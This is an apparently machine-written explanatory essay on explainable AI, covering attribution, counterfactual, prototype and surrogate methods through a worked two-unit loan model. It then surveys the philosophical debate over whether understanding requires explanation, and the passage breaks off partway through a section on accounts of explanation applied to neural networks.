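# Understanding versus explanation as the goal of explainable AI

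## What explainable AI produces, and what "explanation" and "understanding" mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of machine-learning models intelligible to people. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score credit and hospitals use them to support diagnosis, and the people affected often want to know why they got a particular result. XAI researchers have developed many tools in response. Philosophers disagree about whether these tools should provide explanations of a model or an understanding of it, and about whether one is possible without the other.

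A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, and anyone with a copy of it can print out every weight. Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists who know all these numbers still do not understand what the network does with them, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data. They also cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation opaque when it contains too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. A model is opaque, then, if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can read every number in it. Even a simple model can be opaque if it is large enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a weighted sum becomes incomprehensible once hundreds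 or thousands of features contribute to it, although each weight can be inspected.

### A network small enough to work by hand

It helps to have a network at the other extreme. Suppose a lender decides on loans with a model that takes two inputs, the applicant's income x and debt y, both in tens of thousands of pounds. Only the gap between them, x − y, matters. Two hidden units (units that sit between input and output) process the gap, and the model combines their values into a score:

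h1 = max(0, x − y)

h2 = max(0, x − y − 3)

score = h1 − 2·h2

The model approves the loan if the score is at least 2. The unit h1 passes the gap on, or gives zero when debt exceeds income. The unit h2 stays at zero until the gap passes 3 and then counts the excess, which the model doubles and subtracts. Here are two applicants, Ana and Ben:

| Applicant | Income x | Debt y | Gap | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
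|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | refuse |

Ana and Ben get the same score for different reasons. Ana has too little left over after her debt, while Ben has too much by the model's rule. The score equals the gap for gaps up to 3, and 6 minus the gap beyond that, so it is at least 2 only when the gap is between 2 and 4. The model therefore turns down everyone with more than £40,000 to spare. Nobody at the lender intended this, and looking at Ana's case alone wouldn't reveal it.

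### What the methods deliver

Feature attributions, the most familiar product of XAI, score how much each input feature contributed to an output. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a short weighted sum of features to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In their example of a model that predicts flu, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts outside its training set, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

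Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts with the output expected from the model before anything is known about the case, then divides the difference between that and the actual output among the features. A feature's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages over every order, a rule from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method that explains an output as a sum of feature contributions and meets three conditions they consider desirable, one being that the contributions add up to the output.

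Ben's case shows the procedure, with a single reference applicant standing in for the average to keep the sums short. This applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a score of 3, while Ben's score is 1. Changing the reference income to Ben's lowers the score from 3 to −1, and then changing the debt to his raises it to 1. In the other order, changing the debt lowers the score from 3 to 1, and changing the income leaves it there. Income therefore changes the score by −4 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of −2, while debt changes it by +2 and −2, an average of 0. The attribution therefore assigns the whole difference to Ben's income and none to his debt, yet he would have got the loan with a debt of 5 instead of 4. A different reference applicant would have given different numbers. In their survey of the field, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*,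 Vidal and Ferry (2026) also stress that SHAP-style scores depend heavily on the rule chosen for what the model would output when only some of the features are known.

Saliency maps do a similar job for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute how steeply the score for a class, such as "dog", would change with each pixel, and display the result as an image in which the influential pixels stand out. The map shows the size of each slope but not its sign. Applied to the loan model, this method gives Ana and Ben identical maps, with a 1 for income and a 1 for debt, although extra income would raise Ana's score and lower Ben's.

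A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome, ideally the smallest such change, without describing the model's inner workings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions. Their example is a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. If only income may change, Ana would have been approved with £10,000 more and Ben with £10,000 less. Ben's counterfactual is true of the model, but it fails the further requirements that Vidal and Ferry list for a good counterfactual, including that it be plausible and that the person could act on it. Of the products covered so far, it is also the only one that would make Ben suspect something had gone wrong.

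Other methods explain by example, pointing to similar cases in the training data or to prototypes, which are representative cases of a class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that sorts photographs of birds into 200 species by comparing parts of each picture with learned prototypical parts. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity score was 3.954 for the head of a prototypical clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network computes its answer from these scores, so the explanation shown to the user is part of the calculation. Most of the other methods here are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a model that already exists.

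The remaining family of methods builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and that people can reason about in its place. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) started with a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) that predicted patients' risk of type II diabetes. They generated artificial patients, recorded the forest's prediction for each, and grew a single decision tree, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce those predictions.

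How good the imitation is, researchers call its fidelity. In the simplest case this is the share of inputs on which surrogate and model decide alike:

fidelity = (number of test inputs on which both give the same output) ÷ (number of test inputs)

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the model, not how accurate either is about the world, so a surrogate can copy a bad model perfectly. The rule "approve if the gap is at least 2", used as a surrogate for the loan model, agrees with it on every gap up to 4 and disagrees on every gap above that. If one applicant in ten has a gap above 4, the rule's fidelity is 90%. It matches the model on Ana but not on Ben, and most lenders would prefer it to the model. Real surrogates often have similar fidelity. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), decision trees agreed with the deep models they summarised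 on 89% of examples on average, so they were wrong about the model's output in about one case in nine. Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that turns any random forest into a single tree with exactly the same output on every input, although finding that tree is computationally hard.

An explanation can also be faithful in one region and not elsewhere, so it matters whether it is local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Attributions and counterfactuals are usually local, and a surrogate that covers all inputs is global. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters near one input may matter little overall, and vice versa. A weighted sum that LIME fits close to Ana will show income pushing the score up, and one that it fits close to Ben will show income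 pushing it down. Each is faithful where it was fitted, but neither shows the band from 2 to 4. Bastani and colleagues prefer global explanations because with local ones the data scientist has to check every prediction separately. Ribeiro and colleagues try to get a global view by explaining a small set of representative predictions.

### What the words mean

The inventors of these methods call all their products explanations, but they mean different things by the word. For Ribeiro and colleagues, an explanation is a text or picture that gives a qualitative grasp of how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee define it as a simpler model that approximates the original. Wachter and colleagues mean a statement about the external facts on which a decision depended, as opposed to the usual attempt to convey an algorithm's internal logic. Writers also disagree about how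 interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable while an interpretable one may still yield no valid explanation, and a third group uses the two words interchangeably.

Philosophers of science use stricter terms, calling the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. If a split dishwasher hose leaves water on the kitchen floor, the water is the explanandum and the split hose is the explanans. With a machine-learning model, the explanandum could be at least three things, so one has to say which is meant. It may be a single output, such as Ben's refusal, or the workings of the model that produced it. It may also be something outside the model, as when one uses a skin-cancer classifier to learn what makes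 a mole malignant. Knoks and Raleigh warn in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* that authors often discuss explaining a model and using a model to explain the world in a single paper, and that "explanation" does not always mean the same thing in the two discussions.

Factivity is the requirement that an explanation, or the information through which someone understands something, be true. Traditional theories of explanation apply it to both the explanans (what explains) and the explanandum (what is explained). Without it, Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, would count as a genuine explanation of the motions in the sky. The philosopher Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), repeats an example from Duncan Pritchard. A man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring did, does not understand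 why it burned down, even though his belief would account for the fire.

That example concerns understanding-why, also called explanatory understanding, which means understanding why one particular thing is the case. It requires more than knowing the reason. Páez describes someone who has often heard from good sources that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming, but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. On Páez's account, this person does not understand why the earth is warming, because understanding why requires being able to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different.

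Objectual understanding means grasping how the parts of a whole system or subject depend on one another. Someone who understands a city's underground network this way can work out which journeys a station closure will disrupt and which lines will fill up, without having learned an answer for each closure. Páez reports that nearly all epistemologists consider understanding-why factive, but many allow that objectual understanding can rest on some falsehoods. An underground map, for example, is better because it distorts the distances and the course of the tunnels.

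Functional understanding is knowing what a system is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, without knowing how it works inside. The owner of an alarm clock understands functionally why it beeps at seven, because she set it to wake her then. A clockmaker also knows that it beeps because a circuit has closed between the battery and the buzzer. Páez takes this distinction between functional and mechanistic understanding from the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld.

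A person can understand the loan model in each of these ways. A clerk who has submitted several hundred applications and noticed that approvals fall inside a band understands it functionally. A colleague who can trace Ben's refusal to the unit h2, which became active when his gap passed 3 and lowered his score by 4 points, understands why the model refused him. Someone has objectual understanding if they see how h1 and h2 together make the score rise to a peak at a gap of 3 and then fall, and can therefore predict the decision for any applicant and know which weight to change to remove the band.

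A patient reader can have all of this for a network of two units, and the dispute is about what to aim for when there are millions. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, as summarised by Beisbart and Räz, hold that neural networks are already explainable because several existing accounts of explanation, including a causal one, apply to their outputs. Complexity makes these explanations hard to understand, but they are still explanations, and what people lack is a version they can follow. On this view, the arithmetic that leads from Ben's 9 and 4 to a score of 1 explains his refusal, and the corresponding arithmetic in an enormous network explains its output too, even if few people could ever get through it. Páez argues that nobody can obtain a true explanation of an opaque model's decisions, so XAI should aim at understanding instead and accept simplified, partly false models of the model as a means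 to it.

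## Whether understanding something requires an explanation of it: the dispute in philosophy

Páez's proposal to replace explanation with understanding works only if people can understand things they cannot explain. Many philosophers of science deny that this is possible. The dispute developed around examples involving planets, gases and atoms, and it is easiest to follow with them.

Carl Hempel, whose work shaped most later discussion, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts. For example, we can explain why a copper rod grew longer by deducing it from the fact that someone heated the rod and the law that copper expands when heated. Wesley Salmon came to think that an explanation must instead show what caused the event. They agreed that understanding is what a person gets out of a good explanation, and Páez reports that both treated it as a psychological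 by-product that a philosophical theory could leave out. Their reason was that a conclusion can follow from true premises whether or not the reader understands the explanation.

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that an adequate theory of explanation must show how explanations give us understanding, and *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* starts from the same challenge. In *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, Skow argues that the challenge is misguided. Most philosophers accept that explanation is whatever produces understanding, but he thinks they cannot use that idea to judge between theories of explanation.

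### The feeling of understanding

People judge that they have understood something by a feeling that it has fallen into place. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling often reflects overconfidence, which would make it poor evidence that an explanation is good. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that Trout cited no studies of explanation in particular, and that critics have since attacked the methods used to support the idea of a general bias towards overconfidence.

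Better evidence comes from the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues, who asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew the workings of various devices and systems. The participants rated their original knowledge again after trying to explain in detail how each one worked, again after answering questions that experts consider central, and a last time after reading a short expert explanation. The ratings dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked at how little they had known. People did not overrate their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories in this way. Ylikoski suspects that scientists also overrate their understanding, partly because journals give detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. He offers this as a hypothesis, since Keil's participants were ordinary people.

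So Trout was right to distrust the feeling of understanding, but that doesn't mean understanding is only a feeling. Keil's experiments count against that idea, because participants could not have discovered that they had overrated their understanding if it were the same as the feeling. Ylikoski concludes that understanding is an ability. A person who understands something can control it, predict what it will do, or explain it to others, and an observer can check each of these without asking how the person feels.

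### Accounts that build understanding on explanation

Henk de Regt also ties understanding to what scientists can do. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) he separates understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it, from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it. He connects the two by holding that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the observations (empirical adequacy) and is internally consistent.

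Intelligibility is de Regt's term for the qualities of a theory that let its users work with it. His test is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. The kinetic theory of gases, on which a gas consists of molecules in motion, passes this test. When a gas is heated in a closed container, its molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can work this out without an equation. Someone who could only calculate the pressure from the gas law would get the right answer but fail the test.

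De Regt offers this as one of several possible tests, and a theory may pass it for one group of scientists but fail it for another. Many of Newton's contemporaries found gravity unintelligible because they could not see how one body could act on another across empty space. Later physicists grew up with the idea and reasoned with it fluently. De Regt counts any set of guiding principles as a theory, formal or not, in answer to critics who say that experimenters and model-builders often understand things without one.

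Although his account puts much weight on skill, its criterion makes an explanation necessary for understanding a phenomenon, as Dellsén notes in *Beyond Explanation*. The skill matters because scientists need it to construct the explanation.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing its parts. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws, and knows from a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them, but cannot see how they follow. This person knows every part of a correct explanation but does not understand why the planets move as Kepler said, because they lack a direct appreciation of how the parts fit together. Strevens acknowledges that he has no theory of this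 appreciation.

Strevens also disagrees with de Regt about how much skill understanding requires. Most people who understand the tides could not have worked out the explanation from gravitational physics. Strevens thinks they only need to follow the explanation and see how the tides result from it. He treats the ability to use a theory to explain a range of things as a separate achievement, which he calls understanding with the theory. A historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory very well in this sense. But the eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston did not understand combustion, because no such substance exists.

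Physicists clearly understand general relativity, but if it is a fundamental theory, no deeper law explains it, and the simple view would imply that nobody can understand it. Strevens uses the distinction to answer that physicists understand with relativity, in that they can use it to explain other things, but that no one understands why it is true.

The fullest account of this kind comes from Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*. Each phenomenon, on his account, has an explanatory nexus, which consists of all the correct explanations of it and the relations between them. An explanation is correct if it meets four conditions:

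- the thing it explains is at least approximately true;
- what it cites makes a difference to that thing;
- it fits one's reasonable commitments about what exists;
- it satisfies the standards of the field in question.

Khalifa's account treats understanding as a matter of degree. One person understands why something happened better than another if, other things being equal, she grasps more of the nexus or her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. For example, someone who knows only that an asteroid struck the earth understands the extinction of the dinosaurs less well than someone who also knows how the impact led to it: debris blocked the sunlight, plants then failed, and large animals starved first. A palaeontologist who knows the same things but has also compared the asteroid with rival explanations, such as volcanic eruptions, and weighed the evidence for each understands the extinction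 better than either of them, because her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge.

Khalifa's *EMU Defended* also restates a stronger thesis, which he put to theorists of understanding as a challenge in 2012. He proposed that any philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding can be captured "without loss" by ideas about how we come to know explanations. He meant this as a foil, so that anyone who claims a new subject for philosophy must show something that the older work on explanation leaves out.

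These three accounts differ on what a person must do with an explanation to understand something. According to Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, a student who has memorized an explanation has some understanding, but not much. Strevens would say that the student does not yet understand if they cannot see how the explanation works. But on all three accounts, a scientist needs an explanation to understand why something happens.

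### Lipton's cases and the replies to them

Peter Lipton argued in his posthumous essay "Understanding without Explanation" (2009) that a person can understand something without having an explanation of it. He agreed that explanations set the standard for understanding, but he identified understanding with the benefits an explanation gives a person. He listed four: knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible, and of how different things belong together. Someone who gets one of these in another way understands without an explanation.

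Lipton's best-known case is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from the earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars for a few weeks. A person who turns the handle of an orrery can see that this happens because the earth, on its faster inner track, overtakes Mars. Lipton supposed that this person might be unable to put what they have learned into words. He thought a scientist who has become expert at using a complicated machine might likewise know what causes what inside it without being able to say so. Lipton held that an explanation has to be explicit but understanding can be tacit, so a person can understand something without having an explanation of it.

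Strevens replies that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to state it, as the person at the orrery does, and that someone else could state it. Khalifa makes a similar point by imagining three people who all know that flipping a switch makes a device oscillate. Emily can say so in English. Fred, who cannot speak, says so in sign language. Dan has no words for it, but he can flip the switch to show others how the device works. Fred's signing is plainly an explanation, and it is hard to see why Dan's demonstration is not. If putting it into words does matter, then Emily understands more than Dan, because she knows what the sentence refers to and he does not.

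The argument over the orrery is largely about what to call an explanation. Everyone involved agrees that the person with the orrery knows exactly the causal story that an astronomer would give. That person has an explanation if an explanation is a body of information, but not if it is the act of stating that information. The case therefore supports separating understanding something from saying what explains it, but gives little support to any stronger claim.

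Lipton's argument from analogy draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn's observation that scientists learn from model problems and learn to see new problems as similar to them, often without being able to say what the similarity is. A student may come to see a swinging pendulum as like a ball that rolls down one slope and up another. Lipton thought that such similarities show how phenomena belong together, even though nobody has explained anything. Khalifa asks whether the student grasps the general pattern that both problems share. If so, the student has an explanation, because theorists who equate explaining with unifying say that an explanation fits a case into a general pattern, and allow that the pattern may be tacit. If not, the student lacks the reason the pattern would give for why similar problems have similar solutions.

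Two further cases do not depend on tacit knowledge, and the replies to them are less clear-cut. One is Galileo's argument that heavier bodies do not fall faster. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, and the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it would also fall faster. Since it cannot do both, acceleration must be independent of mass. Lipton thought that anyone who follows the argument understands why this must be so, although the scientific explanation depends on the equivalence of gravitational and inertial mass.

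In the other case, someone has fixed a boxing match. Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton held that a spectator who knows only about the fix has some understanding of why Able won, because Able would have won even without the punch.

Strevens argues that the spectator has the wrong explanation and so only thinks he understands. Galileo's argument, Strevens says, appeals to our intuitions about falling bodies. If those intuitions are part of the correct explanation, the listener has grasped part of an explanation. If they are not, the listener has only an impression of understanding.

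Khalifa grants that all of Lipton's cases involve some understanding. He claims only that each has a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give the same understanding and more. Someone who knows about both the fix and the punch understands the result of the fight better than someone who knows only about the fix. Someone who knows what acceleration does depend on can rule out mass, as Galileo did, and also knows more. On this view, explanation is the ideal by which we measure other ways of understanding.

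That position is sensible, but it concedes Lipton's point. If the spectator has some understanding and no correct explanation, then understanding does not require one. Khalifa took a stricter view in his later book. Dellsén reports that the book counts what Galileo's argument gives as "proto-understanding", because on its account even minimal understanding requires an approximately true belief that some particular thing explains the fact in question. Galileo's argument shows only what does not explain acceleration. The later position is more consistent, but harder to believe for anyone who feels that they learn something about *why* from the two stones.

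### Understanding a whole

Lipton considered only understanding why something is the case. Other philosophers have approached the question through objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole system or subject. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as a grasp of how the parts of a large body of information are connected. The connections may be explanatory, but they may also be logical or probabilistic. Linda Zagzebski similarly describes understanding as seeing how the parts of something relate to one another and to the whole, which a map or diagram can convey as well as statements can.

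Zagzebski adds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Keil's results do not refute this, because his participants felt that they understood when they did not, and her claim is about people who do understand. Ylikoski, however, thinks that people sometimes understand without feeling that they do, and so underrate their understanding. If he is right, her claim is harder to defend.

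Stephen Grimm belongs only partly with these two. He defends the old idea that understanding is knowledge of causes, but he counts as a cause anything on which something else depends. He also doubts that objectual understanding and understanding-why differ in what they are about, since a person who understands a system grasps what depends on what within it. Dellsén concludes that, on Grimm's account, a person who understands something would already seem to have an explanation of it.

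Kvanvig's main example against the explanationists is an electron that may go left or right, with an even chance of each. Suppose it goes left. Nothing explains why it went left rather than right, because chance alone settled the matter, yet a physicist can understand the system perfectly well. Khalifa replied, as Dellsén recounts, that we can explain even this. An explanation need not make left more probable than right. It only has to cite something that changes the probabilities from what they would otherwise have been. He borrowed a condition from Christopher Hitchcock. A factor A is relevant to why E happened rather than F, given background facts B, if

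P(E | A and B and (E or F)) ≠ P(E | B and (E or F)).

In words, learning A must change the probability of E once we know that either E or F happened. Dellsén answers with a variation in which the electron passes through one of two devices, each of which sends it left or right with an even chance. The probability of left is 1/2 both before and after we learn which device it went through. The two sides of the formula are equal, so by Khalifa's condition the device is irrelevant to why the electron went left. Dellsén says we still understand the event better for knowing which device it was. A determined explanationist could say that we merely know more about it, and the formula cannot settle whether that is right.

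Dellsén proposes that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. A diagram with arrows from causes to effects is one example of such a model, though he allows other kinds of dependence too. The better the model is on accuracy and comprehensiveness taken together, the more one understands, and how much is enough depends on the context. Because such a model also shows which things do *not* depend on each other, a person can add to it without learning an explanation of the phenomenon, and Dellsén gives three kinds of case in which this happens.

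Some facts may have no explanation. The fine structure constant, roughly 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, and no accepted theory explains why it has that value. If nothing explains it, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than one still looking for the reason.

Another example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain fixed orbits. An electron that jumps between orbits gains or loses a fixed amount of energy, which explains why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Bohr improved our understanding of the atom, but he assumed the fixed orbits without explaining them.

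Finally, people can learn that two things are unconnected. The sun and moon look almost the same size in the sky by coincidence, since the sun is about 400 times wider than the moon and also about 400 times farther away. Astronomers had long suspected a connection. Dellsén similarly holds that Galileo's argument improves our understanding of falling bodies by showing that their acceleration does not depend on mass, without telling us why they fall as they do.

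Bohr's atom seems intuitively the strongest of the three cases. It shows that one can understand a thing by using it to explain something else, but not that one can understand a thing when no explanation is involved at all. An explanationist could adapt what Strevens says about relativity and reply that Bohr understood *with* his model but did not understand why the atom has the orbits it has. The same reply applies to the constant, since learning that it has no explanation is understanding *that* something is so. Dellsén accepts that his opponents can always redescribe the cases in these ways, but objects that they have to, while his own account takes the ordinary descriptions at face value.

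In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski speak of dependence, as Dellsén does, and so may look like his allies. They hold that to understand a phenomenon is to be able to infer correctly what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if something changed, and how to bring about a desired result. The more of these what-if questions a person answers correctly, and the more precisely, the more the person understands. Because the test is public performance, a research group with its instruments and models can have understanding collectively.

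But they do not think that this separates understanding from explanation. For them, an explanation answers a question about a contrast, such as why a city is ethnically segregated rather than mixed, and a successful one enables its audience to answer further what-if questions. Ylikoski allows for tacit understanding, by which someone can predict or control a thing without being able to say how, but he adds that this is not enough in science, because scientists have to state what they know. Lipton's expert with the machine therefore has an everyday understanding of it but not yet a scientific one.

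### Whether one can understand by means of something false

Someone who accepts that understanding requires an explanation may still ask whether the explanation has to be true. Pritchard's example of a man who wrongly blames vandals for his house fire suggests that it does. Strevens makes the same point with creationists who believe that a flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may have a detailed causal story and follow every step of it, but they do not understand how the canyon formed.

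The example of the engineer who uses Newton's physics suggests the opposite. Newton's laws of motion are false, since Einstein's theory of relativity has replaced them, but it would be absurd to tell an engineer that she does not understand why her bridge stands up. For a lorry crossing the bridge at 30 metres per second, relativity changes the result by only about one part in a hundred trillion. Her explanation seems close enough to the truth, and Khalifa asks only that explanations be approximately true.

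Approximate truth is less helpful when a theory describes what happens well but is wrong about the underlying cause. Newton explained the tides by a force that the moon exerts on the sea. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time, and there is no such force. The two theories' predictions nearly agree, but the central claim of Newton's explanation is not a slightly inaccurate version of Einstein's.

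Kvanvig takes the moderate view that a person can understand a subject only if the central claims they rely on are true, though some peripheral ones can be false. His example is the long dominance of the Comanches over the southern plains of North America. A reader who grasps how horses, trade and warfare contributed to it can get a date wrong and still understand it. The view fits understanding of a whole subject better than understanding of a single fact. When understanding rests on a single reason, as with the house fire, there are no peripheral claims that could be false.

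Catherine Elgin thinks Kvanvig concedes too little. A central claim of Copernicus's astronomy, that the earth orbits the sun in a circle, is false, because the orbit is an ellipse. Yet Copernicus understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy, and Kepler, who discovered the ellipse, understood it better still. If central falsehoods ruled out understanding, it would be hard to describe this as progress in understanding. Elgin makes a similar point about a child who learns that human beings descended from apes. Biologists would say humans and modern apes share an ancestor, but the child has begun to understand evolution.

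In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that the ideas through which people understand something need not be true, as long as they are true enough for the purpose at hand. She is especially interested in idealizations, the falsehoods that scientists deliberately build into a model to make some feature of the world easier to grasp. For example, the molecules of an ideal gas have no size and exert no forces on one another, which is not true of any real gas. Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods", a term Páez quotes, and she expects them to remain part of science even as theories improve.

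Strevens accepts that scientists understand through idealized models but denies that they understand through falsehoods. When physicists use the ideal gas to explain Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, they set the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Taken literally, this implies that there are no such forces. Strevens argues that it really means the forces make no difference to the fact that gases approximately obey the law, which is true. On his view, the explanation is correct if this implicit claim is correct. He adds that economists who assume people are perfectly rational explain a result correctly only if irrationality makes no difference to it, which is often far from obvious.

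This gives a usable test of whether an idealized model explains something. A gas that is squeezed and cooled enough turns into a liquid because of the forces between its molecules. The ideal gas model leaves out those forces, so it cannot explain the change. Elgin could agree, because in her terms the model is no longer true enough. She and Strevens will often agree about which models give understanding but disagree about whether it comes from a falsehood or from a truth that the falsehood conveys. Copernicus's circular orbits are harder for Strevens to account for than the ideal gas, because Copernicus believed the orbits were circular and was not using circles to signal that the true shape makes no difference.

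Kuorikoski and Ylikoski apply the requirement of truth to the inferences people draw with the help of a model, rather than to the model itself. Their example is a family of models that began with the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people of two groups live on a grid and move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference can divide the grid into separate areas. No city is a grid and nobody chooses a home this way, but the model can still provide understanding if the inferences people draw from it about real cities are right. De Regt does not require either the model or the inferences to be true. His criterion requires that an explanation agree with the observations, so Newton's account of the tides poses no difficulty for him.

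### Which accounts allow understanding without explanation

| Account | What understanding consists in | Possible without an explanation? | Must what one understands by be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strevens | grasping a correct explanation | no | yes, once one interprets the idealizations |
| Khalifa | grasping correct explanations in a way that resembles scientific knowledge | no, in his later work | approximately |
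| de Regt | having an explanation that rests on a theory one can use | no | no, but it must fit the observations |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | making correct what-if inferences | not in science | the inferences must be |
| Lipton | having the knowledge that an explanation would give | yes | the knowledge must be |
| Kvanvig | grasping how a body of information hangs together | yes | its central claims must be |
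| Dellsén | grasping a good model of dependence relations | yes | accurate enough, and a loss of accuracy can pay for itself |
| Elgin | grasping an account of a subject that is true enough | yes | no |

Apart from Lipton, philosophers who allow understanding without explanation do so for whole systems and subjects. Dellsén says that understanding why a particular thing happened requires an explanation of it, and he rejects Lipton's claim that Galileo's argument is an exception. The view that someone can understand a single event without an explanation therefore has to rely on Lipton's cases, which are the ones explanationists have answered best.

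One can also hold that understanding requires explanation but not truth, as de Regt does. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez later adopts de Regt's account and that of Kuorikoski and Ylikoski for machine learning, though neither account allows for understanding without explanation in science.

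## The view that existing theories of explanation already cover neural networks

Most of the philosophers in that dispute hold that a person needs an explanation to understand why something happened, so it matters whether the outputs of neural networks have explanations at all. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that they do, and that philosophers of science worked out the relevant kinds of explanation long before opaque models became a concern.

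Erasmus and colleagues reject the assumption that complexity makes a model less explainable. Many writers on medical AI assume this, and also that doctors need an explanation before they can tell whether a model deserves their trust. Since the most accurate models tend to be complex, it would follow that the more accurate a model is, the less anyone can judge whether to trust it. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, because accuracy ought to count towards trust.

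Erasmus and colleagues instead propose the indefeasibility thesis, according to which adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. The thesis is about whether something is an explanation, not how good it is, so an explanation that is long, tedious and useless to its audience still counts. They defend the thesis for explanations that scientists can write down, because people who call for explainable AI want somebody to state the causes. The thesis would be easier to defend if "explanation" meant the causes themselves, as it does for some philosophers, since every network would then have an explanation simply because it exists.

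### Four accounts and one classifier

On every account they consider, an explanation consists of an explanans, an explanandum and a process that connects the two. They argue that extra complexity leaves this connection intact, and illustrate the point with a network that checks mammograms for dense breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, and sorts them by density. Its developers, at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. Across four categories, it agreed with expert assessments on 77% of images in the test and on 90% in clinical use. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for images with 18 layers and usually more than 11 million weights.

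Hempel's deductive-nomological account treats an explanation as a deduction from laws and particular facts. If we replace a law with several more detailed laws that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows. For the mammogram classifier, the premises are every weight, the connections between units, the rule that an image goes to the most probable category, and the pixel values of one mammogram. We can calculate the category from these premises.

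Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that the premises make probable rather than certain. For example, a mutated BRCA1 gene makes a patient's breast cancer probable. Further statistical facts may raise or lower the probability, and so strengthen or weaken the explanation, but the kind of inference stays the same. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the classifier's accuracy, citing facts about its training and training images that make it probable that its classifications are right.

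On Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the points where they interact. Headphones cancel noise, for example, because a sound wave meets its inverse. Discovering more processes makes the explanation longer, but it is still causal. Erasmus and colleagues count the operations of each layer in the classifier as processes and the signals between units as interactions.

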